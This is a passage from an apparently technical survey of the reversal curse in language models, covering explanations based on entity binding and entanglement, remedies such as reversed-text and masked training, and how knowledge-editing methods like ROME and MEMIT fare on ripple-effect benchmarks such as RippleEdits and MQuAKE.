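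Early in training, the model almost always answered with the name that appeared last in the question, saying, for example, that Bob's wife was Bob. This error soon became less common but partly returned, and its rate reached about 60% with the plain identity sentences. The length of the names mattered even more. Reverse accuracy was close to 100% when each "name" was a single-token number, but 10% when names were three tokens long. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, because it treats every entity as one token.

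### Entities, names and binding

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, centre their explanation on the difference between an entity and its name. They first removed names from the experiment. Each entity and each relation had its own embedding, so a fact such as (Tom Smith, wife, Mary Stone) was a triple of embeddings, not words. The relations formed six inverse pairs. For one set of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions. For another set, the data contained only one randomly chosen direction of each fact, and the model was tested on the other.

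The networks were ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers, trained in the usual way to predict the last item. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question a score based on where the model ranks the right answer among all candidates (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) and averages these scores. The results ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 and were generally higher when there were more entities to learn from. They slightly overstate performance because they are the best scores reached at any point in 3 million training steps, but the models clearly learned to reverse facts.

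Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Ten entities shared each token, but no two had the same full name. Reverse accuracy was now 0.0% at every network depth tested.

Wang and Sun suggest two causes, the first of which is inconsistency. When "Mary Stone" is the subject of a sentence, the network builds a representation of her in its lower layers from the tokens of her name. When she is the answer, a representation of her has to form in the upper layers, ready to be turned into tokens. Nothing in the network's design makes these two representations the same. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the way a brain joins scattered information into a single percept or concept "binding", and Wang and Sun think that transformers fail to bind the entity as subject to the entity as object. If each entity has a single embedding, the two are already bound.

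The other cause is entanglement, which arises because training can't adjust an entity's representation directly. It can only adjust the weights that build the representation from a name, and other names use the same weights. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β list how active the units of the preceding layer are for each of their names. If L is the training error and η the size of the training step, the change in a is

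Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b.

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error. The second term adds part of the change meant for b, in proportion to αᵀβ, the overlap between the two patterns of activity. If α and β both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.5, a receives its own correction plus half of b's. The patterns for two people called Tom would probably overlap only because they share a name, and the effect builds up from layer to layer.

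To test the first cause, Wang and Sun trained the network to predict the lower layers' representation of the right entity instead of the next token, and to distinguish it from the representations of other entities in the same training batch. This is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but dropped to 0.230 with three lower and eighteen upper layers. It also fell as more entities shared each token, and in deeper networks it was almost zero when 20 entities shared each token. Both trends are consistent with entanglement.

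A wider network helped only slightly. A memory layer, which has a very large number of units but activates few of them at a time, helped much more. It gives each name something close to its own embedding. Extra capacity can't explain the improvement, because a version without the layer did worse with nearly as many parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million). But an ordinary transformer with a memory layer failed to reverse anything. Separating the entities helped only once the network represented each one consistently.

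Wang and Sun also tested the improved network on arithmetic. After learning that X equals 5, that Y equals 3 and that X plus Y equals Z, a model should be able to work out Z. This requires reversing the last fact, which leads from the sum to Z, because the question starts from Z. The improved network reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718, while models that predicted tokens failed.

The researchers acknowledge that they had to build much of the design in by hand. They have to mark where the entities are in the text for the network. The memory layer also assumes that every name refers to a different entity, and would get in the way if two names referred to the same one. This is a problem for the original example, because "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" refer to the same person, and understanding the sentence that joins them means recognizing this. The design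 is better suited to a sentence about two different people, such as "Mary Stone is Tom Smith's wife", than to one of the form "A is B".

### Objective or architecture

Kitouni and colleagues call the failure inherent in next-token prediction, and a good experiment supports them. When they trained networks to predict any part of a sequence from any other part, accuracy on reverse questions about made-up pairs rose from 0% to 100%. This training objective also did better when every objective used the same architecture. But Wang and Sun's models without names learned to reverse facts with the usual kind of objective, which means that kind of objective doesn't make the failure inevitable.

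Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) report another counterexample in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families whose members had ordinary names made of tokens. For half the families, they left out every fact about who was whose father or mother, and tested the models on those facts. All 27 models learned the training data perfectly. They differed only in their random starting point and in the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. With weak weight decay, the models failed on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some still failed, while others got nearly all of them right.

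In the successful models, but not in the failing ones, the middle layers represented each relation in a way that a matrix M could capture, so that sᵀMo was high when the object o stood in that relation to the subject s. Transposing M gives the inverse relation, so the same structure can serve both directions.

This result calls for some caution because the models could also infer a child's father from other facts, such as who the mother's husband was. All members of a family shared a middle name and a surname, which left only the first name to find. Each training text also listed the facts about one family in random order, so a child's name often came before the father's, even if no single sentence named them in that order. The training objective therefore favored one direction less than in the experiments with invented celebrities.

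| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Success on reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitouni and colleagues | Objective | Facts; architecture in a check | 0% to 100% |
| Wang and Sun | Entities with their own embeddings, not names | Next-item prediction, type of network | 0.0% to a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81–0.98 |
| Ma and colleagues | Extra sentences with no new facts | Objective, network | About 0% to nearly 50% |
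| Kim and colleagues | Weight decay, starting point | Objective, network, facts | Under 40% to over 98% in selected models |

Next-token prediction probably allows the reversal failure but doesn't make it inevitable. Training on a fact in one direction doesn't determine how the model will answer in the other. Whether it learns the reverse depends on how its weights represent the entities, which depends on the names, the rest of the data and the training settings. Changing the training objective is one of several remedies, and it may not be a complete one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that recent analyses still find reversal failures in models that predict missing words from the text on both sides.

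Binding alone doesn't explain all the results either. In Zhu, Huang and colleagues' main experiment, each entity was a single token with its own embedding, and the models still failed. The results may differ because Wang and Sun used thousands of entities. It may also matter that each name in Zhu, Huang and colleagues' 60 test pairs occurred in only one training sentence, so the name the test asked for had never been an answer. In Wang and Sun's data, with six relations and random directions, nearly every entity must have been the answer to some other question. This would agree with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which finds that reversal requires training in which the entity to be named is a prediction target. But such training can't be sufficient, because Wang and Sun's entities had the same mixture of roles when they had names, and accuracy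 was still 0.0%.

If the training objective causes the reversal curse, each fact is missing its own reverse link, and the model's grasp of the name may still be sound. If the cause is a failure of binding, the model has one representation of "Mary Stone" for answering questions about her and another for giving her name as an answer, which affects every fact about her. That would be closer to a case in which a particular expression has a fragmentary inferential role.

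Experiments could separate these explanations. If the binding explanation is right, reversal should get harder as names grow longer or more alike, even if the facts and the objective stay the same. Ma and colleagues' results with one-token and three-token names fit this prediction, but the shorter names were also numbers, so length may not explain the difference. Forcing a network to use the same representation for an entity as subject and as answer should also help with facts it has met in only one direction. Wang and Sun's JEPA design does this, but it also changes the objective, so it can't show whether binding is the cause.

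High accuracy after a change of objective is harder to interpret. A model trained to predict the name from the description has learned the reverse directly, and Wang and Sun object that such methods sidestep the problem, because the model may still store the two directions separately. A better test is to change a fact in one direction after training and check whether the other direction changes too. When Kim and colleagues changed who a woman's husband was in one of their families, the models that could reverse facts usually named her as the new husband's wife, while the other models almost never did.

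## Whether a model that can reverse a fact stores one fact or two

Kim and colleagues' edits suggest that a fact and its reverse can depend on the same weights. Most remedies for the reversal curse only train the model to produce the name from the description as well as the description from the name. Such a model may answer in both directions and still store the fact and its reverse separately.

### Reversed text

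In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. A program first finds the names and keeps their words in order, so "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise". The researchers compare the reversed text to a second language. The test questions are in ordinary English, so the method works only if what the model learns from reversed text carries over to ordinary English.

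In a test with made-up pairs, the training data gave every pair in the forward direction but only half of them in reverse. After ordinary training, models got 0% of the missing reverses right. Adding reversed text that kept the words within each name in order raised accuracy to 100%. When the words within names were reversed too, accuracy was 95.8% for two-word names, 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names.

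The same group repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. When reversal kept names whole, the model could give a person's full name from the six facts 99.0% of the time, but the surname alone only 0.3% of the time. With word-by-word reversal, it gave the surname 99.3% of the time and never gave the full name. Golovneva and colleagues explain that a model may be able to produce the later words of a name only after the earlier ones. Anyone who knows a person's full name can give the surname, so these models seem to have learned to recite a string of words after a cue without learning who the person is.

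Training on reversed text can also teach a model to reverse relations when it shouldn't. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked for the item before or after B. When the reversed text had no marker to identify it, the models gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. Adding a marker removed these errors.

### Hidden words

Masked training hides some words of a text and trains the model to restore them. If it hides the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model has to predict the name from the description. Models built for this training usually attend in both directions, so they can use the words after a gap as well as those before it.

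*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* compares next-token prediction with gap-filling on the same model, GLM, which supports both. After fine-tuning on name-first facts about invented celebrities, the two-billion-parameter version named 0% of the people from their descriptions when trained by next-token prediction and 88% when trained to fill gaps. Adapting two Llama models to fill gaps with attention in both directions raised their scores from 0% to about 70%.

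How much of the text is hidden during training also matters. Training usually hides a fixed share, often 15% of the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues point out that a long name will then rarely be hidden completely, so the model can usually guess the missing part from the rest of the name. Their best models, trained with a share that varied at random, reversed the made-up pairs perfectly, while training with a fixed share gave only 21% accuracy forwards and 22% backwards on the same pairs.

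Ordinary models can get a similar benefit without any change to their attention. *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) put a passage with gaps in the model's context and trained the model to write the complete passage. The model still predicts one token after another, but the end of a sentence can already be in its context when it produces the beginning. Training this way on 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025 raised the reverse score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 28% to 93%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the passage in the context with random tokens, so the model must have been using the words around the gaps.

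The next table compares the remedies on the invented celebrities. In both columns, the question reverses the order of the training sentences. (Random segments are pieces of up to 25 tokens, whose order the researchers reversed while leaving each piece intact.)

| Training | Source | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Golovneva and colleagues | 0% | 4% |
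| Reversed text, whole names | Golovneva and colleagues | 90% | 6% |
| Reversed text, random segments | Golovneva and colleagues | 99% | 70% |
| Gaps, attention in both directions | *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* | 68–72% | No significant gain |
| Masked fine-tuning | Pan and colleagues | 95% | 92% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since Pan and colleagues scored answers by the share of correct words and the others required the whole answer. Pan and colleagues also got only 12.5% for names when they reversed the text but kept names whole, possibly because they trained on a single wording of each fact. But the second and third rows come from the same model and differ greatly in the last column. Keeping only names whole leaves the descriptions scrambled, so the model learns to produce names but not descriptions. Golovneva and colleagues conclude that the units kept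 whole during reversal have to match what the model must later produce. This would be expected if the model learns each reverse answer by being trained to produce it.

### What masked diffusion models share

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in a row of gaps over several steps, in any order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with three ordinary ones. After fine-tuning on parent-child facts stated in one direction, the diffusion models correctly answered 44% to 54% of the reverse questions, while the ordinary models correctly answered 0.5% to 16%.

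The usual explanation is that training sometimes hides A in "A is B". The paper finds this incomplete because such training teaches the model to fill the gap in "[blank] is B", where the gap comes before B. The reverse question has the form "B is [blank]", where the gap comes after B. A complete explanation would also have to cover what connects the two forms.

In a one-layer model, the connection is easy to find. The support that a visible word B at position j gives to the answer A in a gap at position i is

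α_{i,j} Y_{A,B}.

Here Y_{A,B} is a stored number that measures how strongly B suggests A, and α_{i,j} is the attention from the blank to B. Most current transformers represent position in a way that affects the attention but leaves Y unchanged. Training on "[blank] is B" raises Y_{A,B}, and the question "B is [blank]" uses the same number. The paper also proves that, under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores for B in the two word orders tend to rise and fall together. So the model can usually use the stored number in either word order.

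An experiment with one-layer models supports this account. The models differed only in how they represented position. Reverse accuracy on sequences of ten tokens was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% with the method most current models use, and 99.8% with a method that keeps the content part of the attention score the same in both orders. Forward accuracy was above 98% in all three cases.

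However, in both sentences that share Y_{A,B}, B is the cue and A is the word to be predicted. Recalling B from A uses a different entry, Y_{B,A}. Masked training raises both entries because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. The model therefore uses one entry for both word orders but separate entries for the two directions of recall.

The difference between storing one fact and storing two would show up if the fact changed. Suppose a one-layer model has learned "Tom's wife is Mary" and then trains on "Tom's wife is Jane". When training hides "Jane", it strengthens the link from Tom to Jane and weakens the link from Tom to Mary. When it hides "Tom", it strengthens the link from Jane to Tom. But "Mary" doesn't occur in the new sentence, so nothing weakens the link from Mary to Tom. The model would name Jane as Tom's wife but could still name Tom as the husband of both women. This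 follows from the equations for one layer. A deep network, where many facts share the same weights, might behave differently.

### The search for a shared representation

Coda-Forno and colleagues investigate whether masked training gives a model one representation of a fact or two. They start from latent learning, which Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) define in *Latent learning* as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful in a future one. A model capable of latent learning could learn "A is B" and later answer the reverse question without having practised it.

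The study compared masked models, which have attention in both directions, with ordinary models after Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning. It used three datasets. The first, Simple Reversal, consists of three-token facts about 1,000 entities. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all of its 40,000 possible sentences except the reverses of 200 facts, which served as the test. The second dataset contains comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the third is the invented celebrities. For these two they used BERT-Large, a masked model with 340 million parameters, and Gemma 3, an ordinary model with four billion. The "source" is the entity that comes first in the training sentence and is the answer to a reverse question.

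| Dataset | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | Either, if training never hides the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers still hid the relation and the other entity but always left the source visible. The result for masked models may be partly due to their never having to produce the source's name in training. But in masked fine-tuning, the model did have to write out the source as part of the complete passage, though it could copy it from its context. Evidently the model has to practise working out the source from the rest of the sentence.

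In a further experiment, the researchers trained a masked model on "A > B", where ">" stands for the relation, and hid A and the relation but never B. The model then scored 0% on "A > [blank]", although it had processed the complete sentence throughout training. Training it to recover A from B had not enabled it to recover B from A.

The models had learned more than that A and B belong together, though. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues grant that one could therefore credit the masked models with latent learning on their behaviour alone. This leaves open how the models store the facts.

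The researchers used two tests to find out. For the first, they recorded the activity inside each layer at the point where the model is about to give its answer. This activity is a list of numbers, or vector. They then measured the cosine distance between the vector u for a fact and the vector v for its reverse,

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For comparison, they also measured the distances between facts with the same source and between unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the reverse was far from the forward fact under both kinds of training. In the masked models it looked much like an unrelated fact.

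Two distant vectors might still be related in a regular way. In some models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", and the step from a fact to its reverse might be regular in the same way. The second test therefore subtracted the vector for the reverse from the vector for the fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. It then used a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In models with masked fine-tuning, the probe was no better than chance, at about 50%, at distinguishing reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. It mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts that had the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as distinct entries.

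This conclusion is reasonable, but the tests of representation support it less strongly than the experiments with hidden words do. The models are small by current standards, and 20 facts are very few. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear mapping from facts to their reverses. The two tests also give conflicting results about which kind of training makes a model group facts more by their source.

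A more basic difficulty is that the model is about to produce B when it answers the forward question and A when it answers the reverse, so its activity may differ for that reason alone, even if both answers come from the same weights. In Kim and colleagues' successful models, a single matrix M captured a relation and its transpose captured the inverse. Applying M to one person and its transpose to another can give two vectors that have little in common, so the distance test might indicate two entries even there. In reply to a similar worry, Coda-Forno and colleagues say that a unified representation should at least bring the two directions closer together than unrelated facts. That seems right if "representation" means the activity at the answer, but less so if it means the weights that produce the answer.

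Kitouni and colleagues found a hint of shared structure when they plotted the entities in one of their masked models along the two directions in which the representations varied most. The plot showed a regular shift between groups of entities that was absent from the ordinary model. But the task was a toy one, and a plot of entities doesn't show that any fact shares an entry with its reverse.

### What would show a single entry

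A model could answer correctly in both directions by storing a fact as two separate entries, so correct answers are poor evidence of inferential integration. Two entries would also explain the multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues just as well as one, so those results don't show which the model stores.

Changing the fact would give better evidence. A researcher could teach a model, in the forward direction only, that Daphne Barrington directed a different film. If the model has a single entry, it should now name Barrington when asked who directed the new film, and no longer name her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". Both results are necessary, because a model that gives the new reverse answer but keeps the old one has added an entry without correcting the first. Tests of this kind exist for knowledge edits.

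A researcher could also test this by disabling the weights that the forward answer depends on. If both answers rely on a shared entry, the reverse answer should fail too, while other facts about the same person survive. This control is needed because damage to everything the model has stored about Barrington would remove both answers, whether it stored one fact or two.

Another possible test is how a model learns new facts. A model with a shared entry should be able to reverse a new fact after training on only the forward sentence, without practice in producing the first entity from the second. Masked training failed this test. Ma and colleagues' identity bridge comes closer to passing, since none of its training sentences cues the model with Bob to produce Alice. Wang and Sun's method, which predicts entities instead of words, also comes closer.

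Storing a fact as two entries would be harmless if every change reached both. Masked training teaches the new fact in both directions, but in the one-layer example it doesn't delete the old reverse entry, which still lists Tom as Mary's husband.

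## How a single fact is edited and which consequences fail to follow

Most methods for editing a model's facts aim to change one stored association and leave everything else unchanged, so the consequences of the edited fact change only if the model itself connects them to that fact.

### Writing a new fact into a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The first step is to find where a model recalls a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the activity in every layer. They then reran each prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" became more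 likely again, that point in the network probably mattered for recalling the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Each transformer layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. At the end of the name, the feed-forward networks had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and output what the model has stored about it.

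ROME treats the second weight matrix of such a network, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is a vector that represents the subject, and the value v = Wk is a vector that carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. It computes the key k\*. It puts the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the activity that reaches W at the last token of the name.
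2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model likely to complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*.

The formula for the last step is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Of all the matrices that turn k\* into exactly v\*, the edited matrix changes the outputs for other keys the least. The edit adds a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank one.

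As a two-dimensional example of the formula, let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), the old value, which stands for Seattle, is also (1, 0). If the new value, for Paris, is (0, 1), the required change is Λ = (−1, 1). The added matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so Ŵ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 2).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
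|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly overlapping | (1.4, 1.6) | (0.8, 2.2) |

The output for the key at right angles is unchanged. The output for the overlapping key shifts by 0.6 of the change, although nobody meant to edit that subject. Wang and Sun's entanglement is the same effect in ordinary training.

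Two later methods build on ROME. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the least-squares fit to all the new values. *AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old facts more strictly. According to *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), it confines the update to directions at right angles to the keys of facts it should preserve, so those keys still produce their old values. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) in this way would disturb the output for (0, 1) instead, but a real layer has thousands of dimensions and so has much more room for such updates.

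All three methods look up a fact by its subject. Editing the fact about Tim Cook's job changes the output for Tim Cook's key, but the question "Who is the CEO of Apple?" uses Apple's key. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* states that the model must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". An edit may therefore fail in reverse, because the formula is meant to leave the outputs for other subjects, including Apple, unchanged.

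Edits usually did carry over in Kim and colleagues' transformers that could reverse facts, so whether an edit carries over depends on the model as well as the editing method.

### Six tests of an edit

ROME does very well on the usual tests. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit. Such tests check that the model gives the new fact, even when the prompt is reworded, and that unrelated facts stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that a test should also cover facts that follow from the new one. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

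| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Aliases | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
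| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity check that the edit hasn't changed too much, and the other tests check that it has changed enough. In this example, logical generalization is a reversal, because "sibling" is symmetric. Other relations involve different rules; for instance, if a person's mother changes, that person's siblings should change too.

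It isn't always clear which other facts an edit should change. Under one of the benchmark's own rules, siblings have the same mother, so arguably, editing someone's sibling should sometimes change their mother too.

Cohen and colleagues built their edits from Wikidata, using 2,000 facts recently added to the database, 1,000 made-up false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. A model could fail a test because the edit didn't work, or because it never knew the other facts that the answer requires. The researchers therefore left out every edit after which the model didn't give the new fact, and every test question that depended on facts the model couldn't supply beforehand. Before asking about someone's new siblings, for example, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. Depending on the model and the type of edit, between 29% and 94% of the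 questions remained.

This filtering favours the editing methods, but the results were still poor. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to work out the changes to the weights. Average accuracy over the six tests ranged from 38% to 66%. These averages overstate how well the methods spread a fact, because they include the alias test, where accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. On GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition, while MEND scored 39.1% on logical generalization but only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of composition.

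The high alias scores show that an edit isn't tied to a single string of words. A model that has learned that "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" are the same person presumably gives them similar keys, so both names lead to the new value. This is a consequence of the edit that nobody wrote in separately, but it requires no second fact about Carminowe or Paisley Park Records.

On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. ROME did better on larger models.

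Relation specificity was also low, at 37.6% for ROME on GPT-2. The filtering means the model knew these facts before the edit. So after an edit gave someone a new sibling, the model often could no longer name that person's mother. An edit can therefore fail to update facts that follow from it and also damage unrelated facts.

### Stating the fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared these edits with a much simpler method that leaves the weights unchanged. They put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that". This method outperformed ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion parameters).

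But logical generalization could be difficult even with the fact in context. For edits to popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 86.1% on the first kind of composition and 31.0% on logical generalization. In a sample of 100 logical questions, it declined to answer 49% of the time, so the low score may partly reflect caution about an invented scenario, with the model answering "unknown" even when it could have drawn the conclusion.

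Stating the new fact in the prompt doesn't always work better than editing the model's weights, either. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-J's accuracy on RippleEdits was 26.1% with the fact in the prompt and 48.4% with ROME. Vicuna-7B's accuracy was 82.0% with the prompt and 68.7% with ROME. A fact in context helps only a model that is good at using its context, and GPT-J, released in 2021, wasn't trained to follow instructions.

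### What the models answered instead

For three models, Cohen and colleagues took 200 questions that the model got wrong after a ROME edit and sorted the answers into three groups.

| Model | Old answer | "Unknown" or similar | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

Only about a quarter of the edited models' wrong answers repeated the old fact. More often, the models lost the old answer without gaining the new one.

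Among questions whose answers should have changed, the share of old answers may well be higher than the table suggests, because the sample seems to come from all six tests. In the tests for preservation and relation specificity, the old answer is correct, so no failure there can count as a repetition of the old fact. Still, many of the failures must be due to disruption. Any argument from edits to inferential roles has to allow for this, because a missing consequence may result from damage by the editing method and may be weak evidence of how well the model's facts were connected before the edit.

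When the new fact was given in the prompt, evasive answers made up 65% of the failures for GPT-NeoX and 71% for LLaMA. The weights were intact, so damage to them can't explain these evasions. The models seem to have treated the question as being about a hypothetical situation whose details they didn't know.

### Chains of edited facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. If the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Most of the edits replaced true facts with false ones. In one example, James Watt becomes the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the University of Glasgow moves its headquarters to Beijing. From these edits and the unedited fact that Watt worked for the university, the model should be able to infer that the employer of *WALL-E*'s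 creator has its headquarters in Beijing.

Each question joined two to four facts into a chain, and the researchers used only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall individually. They asked every question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-J.

| | Recalls the edited facts | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the question | Answers after writing out steps |
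|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model got many of the questions wrong, although it could recall all the facts. Editing reduced its accuracy by more than 80%. Models edited with MEMIT recalled the new facts more reliably than those edited with ROME, but did slightly worse on the questions. The edited models could usually supply all the individual facts when asked, so missing facts can't explain the drop.

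Writing out the steps raised accuracy with ROME from 7.4% to 19.9%, but that is only half of what the model achieved before the edit. In principle, this should solve the problem, because it puts the edited fact about James Watt into the model's context. It may fall short partly because the model has to recall the edited fact in the middle of a longer text, while ROME sets the new value to produce the right answer to a short prompt.

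Methods that keep the new facts outside the weights do better. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores the edits in a list and has the model break a question into parts, answer each part tentatively, and check the answer against the list before going on. Zhao and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt along with five worked examples, each consisting of a new fact, a question, the steps and the answer. On MQuAKE's false edits, this raised GPT-J's accuracy to 81.7% and Vicuna's to 87.3%. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, which probably made the task easier. But Vicuna had scored only 20.6% with the new fact and no worked examples, so it could evidently combine a new fact with what it already knew, given enough guidance.

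### Recent methods and tests

Park and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on RippleEdits by making 100 edits to popular subjects, one at a time. The next table shows AlphaEdit's scores alongside those Cohen and colleagues obtained for the older methods on GPT-2.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5% | 29.0% | 21.0% |
| Composition I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 48.2% |
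| Composition II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 59.7% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the older scores are averages over random, recent and popular subjects. AlphaEdit also scored 100% on aliases and on preservation. It seems to protect existing facts, as designed, but it is no better at logical generalization. Park and colleagues' own method, SUIT, which is meant to make edits more precise by removing from the key whatever many subjects have in common, scored 25.7% on logical generalization.

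All three methods in Park and colleagues' comparison scored exactly zero on the second kind of composition. This looks suspicious, because the older methods had scored 37.7% and 39.1% on a much weaker model. Very few of these questions may have been usable, or the scoring may have been faulty. In the same comparison, MEMIT scored only 13.1% on aliases, far below what Cohen and colleagues found. The figure for logical generalization is more trustworthy because it agrees with the 18.6% that *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B.

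*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, June 2026) reports a gap of up to 24% between models' scores on edited facts and on the facts those edits entail. The researchers used a program to find rules in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and a language model to turn the rules into questions about the consequences of an edit. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 Large showed the largest gap after fine-tuning under a constraint that keeps the weights close to their old values, scoring 24.58 on edited facts and 0.45 on entailed ones. With ROME, the same model scored 10.23 and 6.08.

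These numbers are weak evidence about ripple effects. A score of 24.58 on the edited facts means that most of the edits failed, and a failed edit can't show whether the consequences of a successful one would follow. Cohen and colleagues' filtering was meant to exclude such cases. A third method, which adjusts individual neurons, scored higher on entailed facts (14.26) than on edited ones (1.34). The more likely explanation seems to be that the model could already answer many of the questions without the edit, such as a sample question asking for Carl Sagan's occupation, although Moteu Ngoli and colleagues regard the result as a sign that the method generalises well.

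Some of the rules aren't entailments, either. In the leading example, the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship changes from British to Australian, and the benchmark requires her husband's nationality to change too, because married people usually share a citizenship. A careful reader who learned that Hobson was Australian might still believe her husband was British. The tests also used only GPT-2 models, which date from 2019. RippleEdits and MQuAKE provide stronger evidence that weight edits fail to spread.

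### Writing in the consequences

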